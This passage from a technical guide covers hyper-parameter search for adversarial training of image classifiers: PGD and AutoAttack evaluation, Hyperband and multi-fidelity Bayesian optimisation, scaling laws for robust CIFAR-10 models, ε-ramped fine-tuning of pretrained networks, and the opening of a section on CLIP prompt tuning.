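The three-point margin is a judgement based on how much the gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack accuracy varies. The gap varied by 2.1 points in the early-stopping table and by 1.4 points across the three weight decays on WRN-34-10. The rest of the margin allows for random error. The gap can vary more with an unfamiliar training loss, as it did with *ExGrad*, where PGD-20 accuracy rose while AutoAttack accuracy fell. Targeted APGD is a better screening attack for such losses. On 1,000 images it takes at most 1.8 million forward passes, equivalent to about 1.6 epochs of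 PGD-AT.

Finalists may be only a percentage point apart, so the second stage needs more than the 1,024 images on which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs AutoAttack. Running AutoAttack on 5,000 images takes roughly as much compute per finalist as 19 epochs of PGD-AT, if the attack fails on half the images.

When the two rankings disagree, the strong attack decides. Its score is the tighter upper bound for each setting, although it can still miss more adversarial examples on one network than on another. Three cases call for more work:

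- If the leading finalists are within random error of each other, train each with more seeds before choosing.
- If the winner under the strong attack was near the bottom of the finalists under PGD-10, the cut-off may have excluded something better. Lower it by another three points and test those saved checkpoints too, which needs no retraining.
- If one finalist's gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack is more than two points wider than the others', run the masking checks on it. If a check fails, repair the attack and rescore all the finalists with it.

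## Searching for settings at an affordable cost

In Pan and Yao's benchmark, PGD-AT on a ResNet-18 took 116 minutes for 100 epochs, so a 110-epoch run takes a little over two hours. A grid of 243 settings would take three weeks on one graphics card. Search methods reduce this time by choosing settings more cleverly, ending poor runs early, or replacing full runs with ones that need less compute. These replacements save the most compute, but they can produce a wrong ranking of the settings.

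### What the search should optimise

Clean and robust accuracy trade off, so a search needs a rule for comparing settings. Mendes and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the two errors:

$$\lambda\cdot\mathrm{Error}(x) + (1-\lambda)\cdot\mathrm{AdvError}(x)$$

Here x is the setting, and they use λ = 0.5. The choice of λ can change which setting is best. Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18 has 82.5% clean accuracy and 48.5% accuracy under AutoAttack when trained with the full attack, and 86.5% and 46.6% when trained with the milder 40/70 attack. With equal weights, the milder attack gives a lower average error, 33.4% against 34.5%. The full attack gives a lower weighted error only if λ is below about 0.32. If λ is the share of inputs that nobody attacks, training with the full attack is better only when attackers alter more than two thirds of the inputs.

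A second rule is to maximise robust accuracy while keeping clean accuracy at or above a set minimum, as Duesterwald and colleagues did. This rule selects the full attack if the minimum is 80%, and the milder one if it is 85%. It is the easiest rule to use when the application has a clear requirement.

The search can also return the Pareto front, the set of all settings that no other setting beats on both measures. Pang's 60/100 version, with 85.7% and 46.0%, is excluded because the 40/70 version is better on both. The 40/100 version is included only because its clean accuracy is 0.04 points higher than the 40/70 version's, a difference far smaller than the noise. With the front, researchers can choose a trade-off after seeing the options, but mapping it takes more trials. A weighted sum finds one point on the front for each λ and can miss points where the front curves inwards.

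### Random search and Bayesian optimisation

Random search draws each hyper-parameter independently from a range. With 27 random settings, there is a 94% chance that at least one is in the best tenth of the search space, however many hyper-parameters there are. A grid of 27 settings over three hyper-parameters covers only three values of each, while 27 random settings cover 27. The trials are independent, so they can all run at once.

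Bayesian optimisation uses the finished trials to choose the next one. It fits a statistical model that predicts the score of every untried setting, along with the uncertainty of that prediction. A common rule then picks the setting with the highest expected improvement:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ A(x)-A_{\text{best}})\big]$$

Suppose the best robust accuracy so far is 50%. The model predicts 50.5% for one setting, with almost no uncertainty, and 49% for another, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The expected improvement is 0.5 points for the first and 0.76 for the second, so the method tries the second, although its predicted score is lower.

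Bayesian optimisation is often only modestly better than random search. In *Hyperband*, Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) tuned eight hyper-parameters of an ordinary convolutional network on three image datasets, giving each method enough compute for 50 full runs. None of the three standard Bayesian optimisers consistently beat random search with twice as much compute. Li and colleagues note that such optimisers do little better than random search when there are many hyper-parameters.

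### Successive halving and Hyperband

Successive halving starts many settings on short runs, drops the worst, and gives the rest longer runs. The original version keeps half of the settings each time, but keeping a third is common:

| Round | Settings | Epochs each | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 4 | 108 |
| 2 | 9 | 12 | 108 |
| 3 | 3 | 36 | 108 |
| 4 | 1 | 108 | 108 |

The search takes 432 epochs, compared with 2,916 for 27 full runs. At Pan and Yao's speed, that is about 8 hours instead of 56.

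The user must choose how many settings to start with. For a fixed budget, more settings mean shorter first runs, and the right balance depends on how early in training good settings outperform the others. Li and colleagues' method, Hyperband, tries several balances in turn. With a maximum of 81 epochs per setting, and keeping the best third after each round, it runs five searches, which start with 81 settings for 1 epoch each, 27 for 3 epochs, 9 for 9, 6 for 27 and 5 for 81. The last search is plain random search. In total, the five searches try 128 settings in 1,701 epochs.

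In Li's experiments, Hyperband was more than 20 times faster than random search. On CIFAR-10, using only the search with the shortest first runs worked far better than using Hyperband's full mixture of searches. *DEHB* (2021), which adds evolutionary search to Hyperband, notes that Hyperband is at worst a constant factor slower than random search. It adds that Hyperband can do worse than Bayesian optimisation in long searches because it doesn't use the results of earlier settings to choose new ones.

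Even shorter trials can work in ordinary training. In *Is One Epoch All You Need For Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization?*, Egelé, Guyon and colleagues (2023) trained 200 random settings for one epoch each, then gave the best three full runs of 100 epochs. This took 500 epochs instead of the 20,000 needed to train all 200 in full, and the final error was about the same. One epoch was enough to separate the good group of settings from the bad in the benchmarks they examined, none of which involved adversarial training.

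With two objectives, halving also needs a rule for choosing which settings to keep. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) points out that any suitable performance indicator can be used. One option is to keep the settings on the current Pareto front first, then those that would be on it if the first group were removed, and so on until the places are full.

### Separate settings for the clean and adversarial phases

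Some people save compute by training on clean images first and switching to adversarial training later. Both phases have a learning rate, a momentum and a batch size. Mendes and colleagues asked whether these should differ between the phases, and whether cheap attacks could speed up the search. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ResNet-18 on SVHN and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with these values:

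| Hyper-parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Learning rate, in each phase | 0.1, 0.01 |
| Momentum, in each phase | 0.9, 0.99 for ResNet-50; 0, 0.9 for the others |
| Batch size, in each phase | 256, 512 for ResNet-50; 128, 256 for the others |
| Attack step size | 0.01, 0.001 |
| Share of training that is adversarial | 0, 30, 50, 70, 100% |
| Share of each batch under attack | 30, 50, 70, 100% |
| Budget ε (1/255) | 2, 4 on ImageNet; 4, 8 on SVHN; 8, 12 on CIFAR-10 |
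| Attack steps | 1 (FGSM), 5, 10, 20 |
| Epochs | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |

The results for all 19,208 configurations have been published as a dataset. Allowing different values in the two phases is justified only if it brings a clear gain, because it raises the number of possible settings eightfold, from 320 to 2,560, before counting budgets, attack steps and epochs.

According to the abstract, tuning the two phases separately reduced adversarial error by up to 43% and clean error by up to 80%. These are the largest gains across a wide range of clean-phase settings, both good and bad. For each setting, Mendes and colleagues compared reusing its values in the adversarial phase with choosing new ones. A poor setting leaves a lot of room for improvement, but someone who had tuned the shared values would not be using it.

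Comparing the best shared setting with the best separate one is more useful for tuning. On average (geometric mean), separate settings reduced adversarial error by 5%, clean error by 9% and the mean of the two by 6%. These reductions are relative, so a 5% reduction in an adversarial error of 50% is 2.5 percentage points. The largest reduction was about 30%, for ResNet-18 with a large budget and only 30% of the epochs in the adversarial phase. The 5% average may be slightly too high, because the separate search includes every shared setting and picks its best from eight times as many candidates, so its best result is more likely to be partly due to chance.

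In the ten cases with the largest gains, the adversarial phase used lower learning rates and smaller batches than the clean phase. Mendes and colleagues suggest that a network already trained on clean images needs only small adjustments to become robust. A sensible first trial is therefore to cut the learning rate tenfold when adversarial training begins and keep the other hyper-parameters unchanged. This does not apply to networks that train on adversarial examples from the first epoch, as in Pang's recipe.

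### Attack steps as a fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a trial that uses less compute approximates the full run. Ordinary tuning lowers fidelity by using fewer epochs or fewer images. Adversarial training can also use fewer attack steps, and Mendes and colleagues measured how well results from these trials correlate with results from PGD-20 training.

On ImageNet, the correlation was above 95% for every attack that took less compute. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it was always above 80% and usually above 90% for PGD-5 and PGD-10. For FGSM, it fell as low as 53%. This must have been on SVHN, because FGSM's correlation stayed above 90% on CIFAR-10. Catastrophic overfitting is a likely reason, because an FGSM trial can collapse under a setting that works well with PGD.

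The correlations cover all the settings, including very poor ones, which any trial would show to be poor. They may be lower among the best few settings, from which the final one is chosen.

On ImageNet, training took up to 66% less time with PGD-5 than with PGD-20, up to 47% less with PGD-10, and up to 83% less with FGSM. These savings are close to the 70%, 47% and 88% expected from the earlier operation count when every image is attacked. The median savings were smaller, at 42%, 28% and 54%, because many configurations attacked only some of the images.

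To exploit the correlations, Mendes and colleagues extended taKG, a Bayesian optimiser from *Practical Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019). It chooses both the next setting and the fidelity at which to try it, weighing what it expects to learn against the cost. They let it vary epochs and attack steps together, and measured how much sooner it reached the final result of each alternative:

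| Alternative | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-18, SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| taKG with epochs only | 1.28 times faster | 2.1 times faster |
| Hyperband with epochs | 1.97 times | 3.7 times |
| Bayesian optimisation with full runs only | 2.45 times | 5.4 times |

On CIFAR-10, the combined method took 22 hours to match the result taKG reached in 32 hours when varying only the epochs. The paper reports a saving of about 40%, but the saving is 31%. Varying only the attack steps did worse than varying only the epochs, so using fewer steps is a useful addition to shorter runs, not a replacement for them.

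The largest speed-up came on SVHN, even though the low-compute attacks correlated least with PGD-20 there. taKG fits a model of how scores change with fidelity, so it can learn to give less weight to uninformative trials. Successive halving uses every ranking without adjusting for how informative it is, so it would probably gain less from the same trials.

Several limits apply to these results. Most hyper-parameters had only two values, often ten times apart, which makes good settings easier to tell from bad ones than in a fine search, and weight decay was not included. No run lasted longer than 16 epochs, which is too short to show the slow decline that Rice and colleagues found after the first learning-rate drop. Mendes and colleagues replayed the optimisers on the stored results, with 20 random seeds each. This is a fair way to compare optimisers, but it confines them to the settings in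 the table. The paper does not name the attack used to measure adversarial error, so gradient masking could have affected some of the scores.

### How cheap trials mislead

Every method that starts with short runs assumes that those runs rank settings roughly as full runs would. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021), a review of the field, states this assumption explicitly. The assumption fails when learning curves cross, because a setting that improves slowly may be dropped before it overtakes the others. Egelé and colleagues call this problem short-horizon bias.

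Weight decay probably causes such a crossing in adversarial training. In Pang's learning curves, networks with smaller weight decays learned faster at first but ended up several points less robust. A search that drops settings after a few epochs may therefore discard the better value. Pang and colleagues did not run successive halving, so this is an inference from their curves.

The update rule gives another reason to expect the problem. Even at 5 × 10⁻⁴, weight decay takes about five epochs to shrink a weight that the loss gradient does not sustain to a third of its size, so a four-epoch trial ends before weight decay has had its full effect.

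Short trials have difficulty ranking settings whose final scores are close. Li and colleagues show that the order of two settings is guaranteed to be correct only once each intermediate score is within half the gap between the two final scores of its own final value. If two settings end one point apart, each intermediate score must be within half a point of that setting's final score. Short trials can rule out settings that are five or ten points worse, but the remaining settings need full runs.

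Other cheap trials have their own distortions:

- **Fewer attack steps** also shorten the attack's reach unless each step grows, to at least 3.2/255 in a five-step trial at a budget of 8/255. Mendes and colleagues kept the step size independent of the number of steps. If their pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each step follows the gradient's sign, twenty steps of 0.001 move a pixel by only 5/255.
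- **Fewer training images** make each epoch cheaper, but if the number of updates stays the same, the network sees each image more often. Robust overfitting may then start earlier than in the full run and favour settings with heavy regularisation.
- **A cheaper scoring attack** can favour settings that mask gradients. Scoring takes little of a trial's compute, so PGD-10 on the validation images is affordable even when training uses fewer steps.

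Running a few settings in both the reduced trial and full training, then comparing the rankings, checks the trial directly. The settings should differ in the hyper-parameter being tested, since a trial can rank learning rates correctly but weight decays wrongly.

### Shortening the schedule in proportion

Much of the accuracy appears after the learning rate drops, and a trial that stops a long schedule early never reaches that drop. *Budgeted Training* (Li, Yumer and Ramanan, 2019) recommends shrinking the whole schedule instead. If the original schedule drops the rate at a third and two thirds of training, the trial drops it at a third and two thirds of its own length.

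They tested this with ordinary training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The full schedule lasted 200 epochs, with the learning rate dropping once, halfway through. The last column is for a learning rate that falls linearly to zero.

| Epochs | Stopped early | Schedule shortened | Linear decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.6% | 86.6% | 89.2% |
| 20 | 84.2% | 90.7% | 92.2% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 93.1% | 94.1% |
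| 100 | 87.5% | 93.9% | 95.4% |
| 200 (full) | 94.3% | – | 95.6% |

With a quarter of the epochs, the shortened schedule comes within about a point of the full run, while stopping early loses seven points. These are clean accuracies, and the linear schedule's lead may not carry over to robustness. In Rice's adversarial runs, a step schedule reached a higher peak than smoother ones. *Stepsize anything* (2025) continues this line of work by deriving a schedule for a fixed number of updates from an optimisation problem. For tuning, the safest choice is to use the same schedule shape in the trial as in the final run.

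Pang's schedule drops the learning rate at epochs 100 and 105 of 110, or at 91% and 95% of training. A 36-epoch trial should therefore drop it after about epochs 33 and 34. A four-epoch trial would make both drops in its last half-epoch, which leaves little time for them to take effect.

Shortened schedules also limit reuse. Once a trial has lowered its learning rate, it cannot simply continue as the first part of a longer run, so each round of halving has to start from new weights. The 432 epochs in the example include these restarts, and continuing the runs would reduce the total to 324. TaKG normally saves more computation because one run also gives a score for every shorter run, but this too requires all lengths to follow the same schedule.

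Shortening the schedule does not solve the problem with weight decay, because the total shrinkage of the weights depends on the number of updates. A trial a third as long applies about a third of the shrinkage. Pang's runs with an earlier learning-rate drop covered only the two smaller weight decays, so they do not show how short trials would rank the values. Until someone tests this, weight decay is best tuned in full runs.

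### Automated tuning and recent practice

Some methods adjust hyper-parameters during a single training process. Bilevel methods treat the hyper-parameters as variables of an outer optimisation problem and update them to improve validation performance. Population-based methods train several networks at once and regularly replace the worst with altered copies of the best. Both usually evaluate a change by its effect over a short stretch of training, so they can also suffer from short-horizon bias.

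Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023), in *AutoLoRa*, automate the fine-tuning of a pretrained network for robustness on a new task. They attribute the sensitivity to hyper-parameters to training on clean and adversarial images, which updates the network's parameters in different directions. Their method sends clean images through a small added branch and updates the main network only on the adversarial loss. It sets the weights of the loss terms from the branch's accuracy a on clean training images. The clean term has weight 1 − a, and a term that keeps the predictions on clean and adversarial images close has weight 6a. When a rises from 50% to 90%, the first weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the second rises from 3 to 5.4.

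The learning rate starts at 0.01 and halves when robust validation accuracy stops improving, a rule modelled on how APGD adjusts its step size. After each halving, training resumes from the best checkpoint so far.

Xu and colleagues compared AutoLoRa with TWINS, an earlier method whose inventors ran a grid search for every task. AutoLoRa's accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.3 to 3.0 points higher on all six datasets with both networks. With ResNet-18, its clean accuracy was up to 1.1 points lower. The researchers chose each method's checkpoint by its accuracy on the test images, which inflates all the scores.

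Most of the gain probably comes from the extra branch. TWINS was 0.04 to 1.3 points less accurate under PGD-10 with the automatic learning rate than in its tuned version. The automatic rate is still useful because it replaces a search with little loss of accuracy. But calling the method parameter-free goes too far, because it uses fixed values for the weight decay, the starting rate, the size of the branch and an exponent on *a*. With a different exponent, accuracy under PGD-10 on CIFAR-100 dropped from 32.7% to 20.2%.

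Recent papers often reuse known training settings instead of searching for new ones. Wang and Liu (2025) and Wang and colleagues (2026) both used Pang's 110-epoch setting for most experiments and trained for 200 epochs only to compare with the best published results. Reusing a setting saves compute and keeps the comparisons consistent, but Pang's was tuned for PGD-AT and may not suit a new loss.

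*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) searched in two phases. For one training method on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, it passed the ten settings with the best adversarial validation accuracy from a first sweep to a second. It selected its final robust models under the APGD attack with cross-entropy. For another loss, it tried weights of 10, 15, 20 and 25, and 25 worked best. A larger weight might have done better, since 25 was the largest tried. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* used NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that evolves a set of trade-offs, on 100 configurations.

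### A search plan for 60 GPU hours

The plan below is for PGD-AT with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It uses Pan and Yao's figure of 1.16 minutes per epoch, which allows 28 full runs in 60 hours. The time per epoch needs to be measured separately for other networks and graphics cards.

| Step | Runs | Epochs | Attack steps in training | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Four weight decays | 4 | 110 | 10 | 8.5 |
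| 2. The same four as cheap trials | 4 | 36 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 3. Random settings | 27 | 36 | 5 | 10.6 |
| 4. Full runs of the best | 9 | 110 | 10 | 19.1 |
| 5. AutoAttack on up to six finalists | – | – | – | 2.2 |
| 6. Two more seeds for the best three, with AutoAttack | 6 | 110 | 10 | 15.0 |
| Total | | | | 57.0 |

Before step 1, the practitioner sets aside 5,000 training images for validation and writes down the objective, including any limit on clean accuracy. They also fix the optimiser, batch size and batch-normalisation mode at their recommended values. Step 1 is the weight-decay sweep described earlier, with four values from 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³ at a learning rate of 0.1.

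Step 2 tests the faster trial, which uses the shortened schedule and attack steps of 3.2/255. If the four weight decays rank in the same order as in the full runs, weight decay can join the random search in step 3. Four settings are weak evidence, though, so if there is any doubt, weight decay stays at the best value from step 1. Step 3 samples the learning rate between 0.05 and 0.2 on a logarithmic scale, label smoothing between 0 and 0.2, and the training budget between 8/255 and 9.6/255. For TRADES, β replaces the training budget.

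Step 4 runs the five best settings from step 3 in full, then repeats the top two with half and double the weight decay, because the best value may change with the learning rate. Step 5 chooses finalists from all 13 full runs using the two-stage procedure described earlier. Step 6 checks that the leading settings did not win by luck. The remaining three hours cover the final test and one or two failed runs.

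With only ten hours, step 1 is the best use of the time, because weight decay has the largest known effect and low-fidelity trials are least reliable for it. With several hundred hours, an optimiser such as taKG can replace step 3 and set the fidelity of each trial. The final full runs should stay in the plan however many hours are available. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) defines the goal as performance at the full budget, regardless of how the search allocates its trials.

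## Carrying settings over to larger models, other data and pretrained networks

A 60-hour search is realistic for a ResNet-18 but not for the largest networks. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that one 400-epoch TRADES run of a large wide residual network takes more than 16 days on four graphics cards. Anyone training at that scale has to take most settings from smaller runs.

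### Wider networks and more data

Optimiser settings seem to carry over well between wide residual networks on CIFAR-10. In Pang's sweep, a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ was the best of three values both on WRN-34-10 and on a network twice as wide. Adding data changes the best settings more, especially the learning rate. Before their main experiments, Bartoldson and colleagues searched for good batch sizes and learning rates at several dataset sizes. The last column shows the learning rate that the linear scaling rule would give, starting from the usual 0.1 at a batch size of 128.

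| Training images | Batch size | Learning rate | Rate under linear scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 million | 1,024 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| More than 10 million, up to 200 million | 2,048 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 300 million | 2,048 | 0.1 | 1.6 |

With 300 million images, the chosen learning rate is a sixteenth of what the rule predicts. This is likely because the number of updates rises from about 10,000 for 10 million images to about 146,000 for 300 million, so the network can train with smaller steps. The rule worked in Pang's experiments because every run lasted 110 epochs on the same 50,000 images.

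Bartoldson's team kept the other settings fixed for networks from 6 to 316 million parameters: ten attack steps of 2/255, TRADES with β = 5, label smoothing of 0.1, a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and weight averaging with a decay of 0.995. These values work across a fiftyfold range of sizes. The paper gives search results only for batch size and learning rate, so it is unknown whether the other values are the best at each size.

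To find out which choices matter most, Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, varying the size, the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps and the training length, with and without a million synthetic images. They fitted a regression model that predicts AutoAttack accuracy from these choices. Synthetic data, the loss and network size contributed most to its predictions. Without synthetic data, accuracy varied widely with the choice between PGD-AT and TRADES and with weight averaging. Adding synthetic data made those two choices matter less and size matter more.

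Someone tuning with plenty of synthetic data can therefore spend less effort on the loss and more on network size. The result for weight averaging is less clear, because every run with averaging lasted 400 epochs and every run without it lasted 100. The regression also predicted results for held-out combinations of the same choices, which is easier than predicting them for a new architecture or dataset.

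### Choosing network size and data for a compute budget

A scaling law predicts how the loss changes with network size and the amount of data, so a few dozen smaller runs can guide one large run. To fit one for adversarial training, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight wide residual networks on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, showing each network almost every image only once. The images came from seven generators of different quality, measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of synthetic and real images and is lower for better synthetic images. The generators' FID ranged from 1.65 to 35.5.

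Their main formula is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images and L the TRADES loss on attacked test images. (Here α and β are fitted exponents, not the step size and the TRADES weight.) The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. E′ is the loss that remains however large both become. B′ and E′ depend on FID, so poorer images raise both the remaining loss and the term for limited data.

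They fitted A, α, β and the best-case constants to 40 runs on the best images, then fitted the two quality effects to runs on three other sets. The formula predicted the losses on two sets left out of the fit. It did poorly when they included the worst images, which needed a more complex formula.

Compute is about 7,822 × N × D operations, so for a fixed budget a larger network means fewer images. Minimising the loss under this constraint gives

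$$N^*\propto C^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)},\qquad D^*\propto C^{\,\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

where C is the compute. The fitted exponents are 0.48 for the network and 0.52 for the data, so ten times the compute calls for a network about 3.0 times as large and 3.3 times as many images. A simpler method, which finds the lowest loss any run reached at each level of compute, gives 3.6 and 2.7 times with good images. With the worst images it gives 5.4 and 1.9 times, because poor images add less and more of the compute should go into the network.

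By this calculation, an earlier record holder, with 267 million parameters and 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, was too large for its compute budget. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million parameters on correspondingly more images and got 71.59%, with 93.11% clean accuracy. The gain of 0.9 points is modest (another team had already raised the record to 71.07% by changing the architecture), but the smaller network also needs less than a third of the compute to classify an image. The formula predicts that a network half the optimal size would need only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss.

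Their largest run, on 500 million images, reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. This was the CIFAR-10 record in 2024, but it may have been beaten since; the RobustBench leaderboard lists later entries.

### How far more compute can go

Debenedetti and colleagues fitted a different curve, to the best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of compute:

$$\text{accuracy}=50.86\cdot C^{\,0.01}$$

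The exponent is so small that ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, for example from 60% to about 61.4%. The best network from Debenedetti's team reached 60.1%, far below Bartoldson's. Data is probably the main reason for the gap, since Debenedetti's team used at most one million synthetic images and found that accuracy rose faster with compute when they included these images. Their curve is therefore a reasonable guide for someone with a small, fixed dataset, but a poor one if they can generate more images.

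Bartoldson's formulas predict a maximum of about 90% accuracy under attack, even with unlimited data. Part of the reason is that some attacked test images no longer show the labelled object. Three members of the team examined the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network, and the team, with GPT-4 as a fourth judge, put 727 of them in this category. If people classify all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy is also about 90%. There were few judges, but the result suggests that 100% is the wrong target at 8/255.

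Borrowed settings can also fail for no apparent reason. Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt a leading recipe from its paper and released code, with the same architecture, loss, attack steps, training length and synthetic data. They got 59.92% accuracy under AutoAttack instead of the published 63.58%, and rechecking the code and hyper-parameters did not close the gap. They conclude that such methods may be sensitive to small changes in the set-up, though an undetected difference in the code could also explain the gap. Anyone who borrows a recipe should reproduce its published score before scaling it up, because a loss of 3.7 points exceeds most gains from tuning.

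### ImageNet and vision transformers

Neither scaling study covers ImageNet. Debenedetti's team thought it would take too much compute, and Bartoldson and colleagues leave open whether their balance between model size and data holds for transformers on ImageNet. The usual perturbation budget on ImageNet is 4/255, half that of CIFAR-10, so the attack's step size has to be smaller too.

The best evidence on regularisation comes from the adaptive weight decay of Ghiasi and colleagues. Its tuned value was about thirty times lower on ImageNet, where the network underfits, than on the CIFAR datasets. A weight decay chosen to limit overfitting on CIFAR-10 can therefore be far too strong on ImageNet, at least for a network of ordinary size.

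Transformers and convolutional networks respond differently to a gradual increase in ε during training. Pang and colleagues found no benefit from it in residual networks. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which it raised both clean and robust accuracy in vision transformers trained from scratch, so it is worth including in the hyper-parameter search for a transformer.

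*A Guide to Robust Generalization* offers the broadest comparison of architectures, covering 40 pretrained networks of 5 to 90 million parameters on six datasets. Convolutional networks did better overall than attention-based ones, and hybrids of the two were promising. The score averages several kinds of disturbance, including noise and blur, so it is not a ranking under AutoAttack. But the benchmark tuned the hyper-parameters of each configuration, whereas the earlier benchmarks it cites used one setting for everything, which can favour the architectures that suit that setting.

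Ngnawé and colleagues make a closer comparison between two modern designs, ConvNeXt (convolutional) and Swin (a transformer), using the base size of each and the same pretraining data. After fine-tuning with their ε schedule at 4/255, ConvNeXt was more robust on all five datasets, by 2 to 14.5 points. The type of layer does not decide robustness on its own, though, since ResNet-50, an older and smaller convolutional network, was no more robust than a plain vision transformer on most of the datasets.

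### Fine-tuning a pretrained network

When training images are scarce, people usually adapt a network that someone else has trained on a large dataset to their own task. Robust fine-tuning uses adversarial training for this adaptation. The starting network, called the backbone, may already be robust, but most public backbones are not.

Which layers to train depends partly on the backbone. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compared training all layers for 50 epochs, training all layers for 5, and training only the final classification layer for 50. Training all layers for 50 epochs was best overall, and in that setting ordinary supervised pretraining on large datasets gave the best results, while robust pretraining added little in the larger networks. With the other two options, robust backbones did clearly better, since a short run or a single layer cannot add much robustness that the backbone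 lacks. TRADES beat PGD-AT overall, even at the benchmark's low β of 1.

Fine-tuning has no standard learning rate. The benchmark tuned separate learning rates and weight decays for the backbone and the new final layer, which makes sense because the final layer starts from random weights. Ngnawé and colleagues used AdamW and searched both values between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹, a far wider range than SGD on CIFAR-10 needs.

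Fine-tuning a non-robust backbone at a constant ε often failed outright. A Swin network fine-tuned at 4/255 to recognise aircraft models reached 7.7% clean accuracy. The attack keeps the network from learning the new task in the early epochs. In 50-epoch runs at 4/255, clean validation accuracy first passed 5% around epoch 10 on Caltech256 (varied everyday objects), around epoch 25 on car models and after epoch 30 on aircraft models. Final accuracy was lower when this delay was longer.

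Their remedy trains on clean images until epoch T₁, then raises ε in a straight line to its full value at epoch T₂:

$$\varepsilon(t)=\varepsilon\cdot\min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1}\right)\right)$$

With T₁ = 12, T₂ = 37 and a full budget of 8/255, for example, the attack budget at epoch 22 is 3.2/255. T₁ is 12 because clean fine-tuning on the aircraft data had nearly converged by that epoch, and T₂ is 37 because that was the average delay at constant ε.

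With this schedule, the Swin network reached 73.8% clean and 32.0% robust accuracy on aircraft. Clean accuracy rose in every case across six backbones and five datasets. At 8/255, robust accuracy rose in 27 of the 30 cases in the paper's table, although the figure in its text is 28. At 4/255, constant ε still gave higher robust accuracy in nine cases, mostly on the easier tasks. The scores come from a ten-step attack, but AutoAttack lowered the scheduled networks' robust accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.2 points in the four cases tested.

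The constant-ε baseline may be weaker than it had to be. The learning rate was searched only for constant ε, which should favour that baseline, but the search lasted 30 minutes, while one full run took between 15 minutes and an hour. The search used a variant of Hyperband, and if every setting scores close to chance for the first 10 to 30 epochs, early scores are a poor guide to the best learning rate. It also ranked learning rates by clean accuracy alone. A better learning rate would probably not fix the worst failures, but it could narrow the gap in the milder cases.

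Ngnawé and colleagues also varied T₁ and T₂ for the Swin network on car models. Each cell gives clean and then robust accuracy.

| T₁ | T₂ | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (constant ε) | 60.2% / 31.9% | 6.5% / 3.2% |
| 0 | 50 | 82.3% / 40.3% | 75.4% / 19.9% |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1% / 48.6% | 74.8% / 26.0% |
| 12 | 12 (sudden jump) | 1.9% / 1.4% | 1.3% / 1.3% |
| 12 | 30 | 83.0% / 47.3% | 78.1% / 26.6% |
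| 12 | 37 (default) | 84.7% / 43.2% | 78.0% / 23.5% |
| 12 | 50 | 84.8% / 35.8% | 81.1% / 16.6% |
| 25 | 50 | 84.3% / 24.8% | 81.0% / 12.1% |

Reaching the full budget at epoch 30 instead of the default 37 gains 3 to 4 points of robust accuracy and loses at most 1.7 points of clean accuracy. The network needs to train for a substantial period at the full budget, and a ramp that lasts until the final epoch leaves no time for this. Jumping from clean images straight to the full budget at epoch 12 destroyed what the network had learned, and it never recovered.

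The same trade-off explains the results of an automatic version, which starts the ramp once clean validation accuracy levels off and stretches it to the end of training. This version avoids failure without tuning T₁, but its robust accuracy was 2 to 7 points below the default schedule's. A reasonable search is to fix T₁ at 25% of the run and try T₂ at 50%, 60% and 75%. These percentages are based on results from one backbone and one dataset.

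The schedule can reduce the robustness of a backbone that is already robust. A robust ConvNeXt fine-tuned on aircraft at a constant 4/255 reached 78.3% clean and 62.0% robust accuracy. Using the schedule instead raised clean accuracy by 1.9 points but lowered robust accuracy by 12.3 points, presumably because the clean phase erased some of the robustness from pretraining. The ordinary ConvNeXt with the schedule had about the same clean accuracy but only 38.0% robust accuracy. If a suitable robust backbone exists, fine-tuning it at a constant ε is the better starting point for a hard task.

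Robust overfitting seems to be a smaller concern in these runs. Ngnawé and colleagues saw almost no decline in robust accuracy over the 50 epochs, so they evaluated the final weights. They show the curves for only three datasets, however, so keeping the best checkpoint is still a sensible precaution.

### Prompt tuning

Fine-tuning can also leave all of the network's weights unchanged. CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog". Prompt tuning replaces the words around the class name with a few learned vectors. Adversarial prompt tuning trains these vectors on attacked images. The attacker may change only the image, within the usual ℓ∞ budget, so the threat model is the same as for an ordinary classifier.

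The network can also classify objects that were not in the tuning data, because a new class needs only a name. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, found that tuning damages this ability. They started from a version of CLIP that already had some robustness, tuned prompts on half of the classes and tested on both halves. These are averages over 11 datasets at 4/255, under PGD with 100 steps:

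| Prompt | Seen classes, clean | Seen classes, robust | Unseen classes, clean | Unseen classes, robust |
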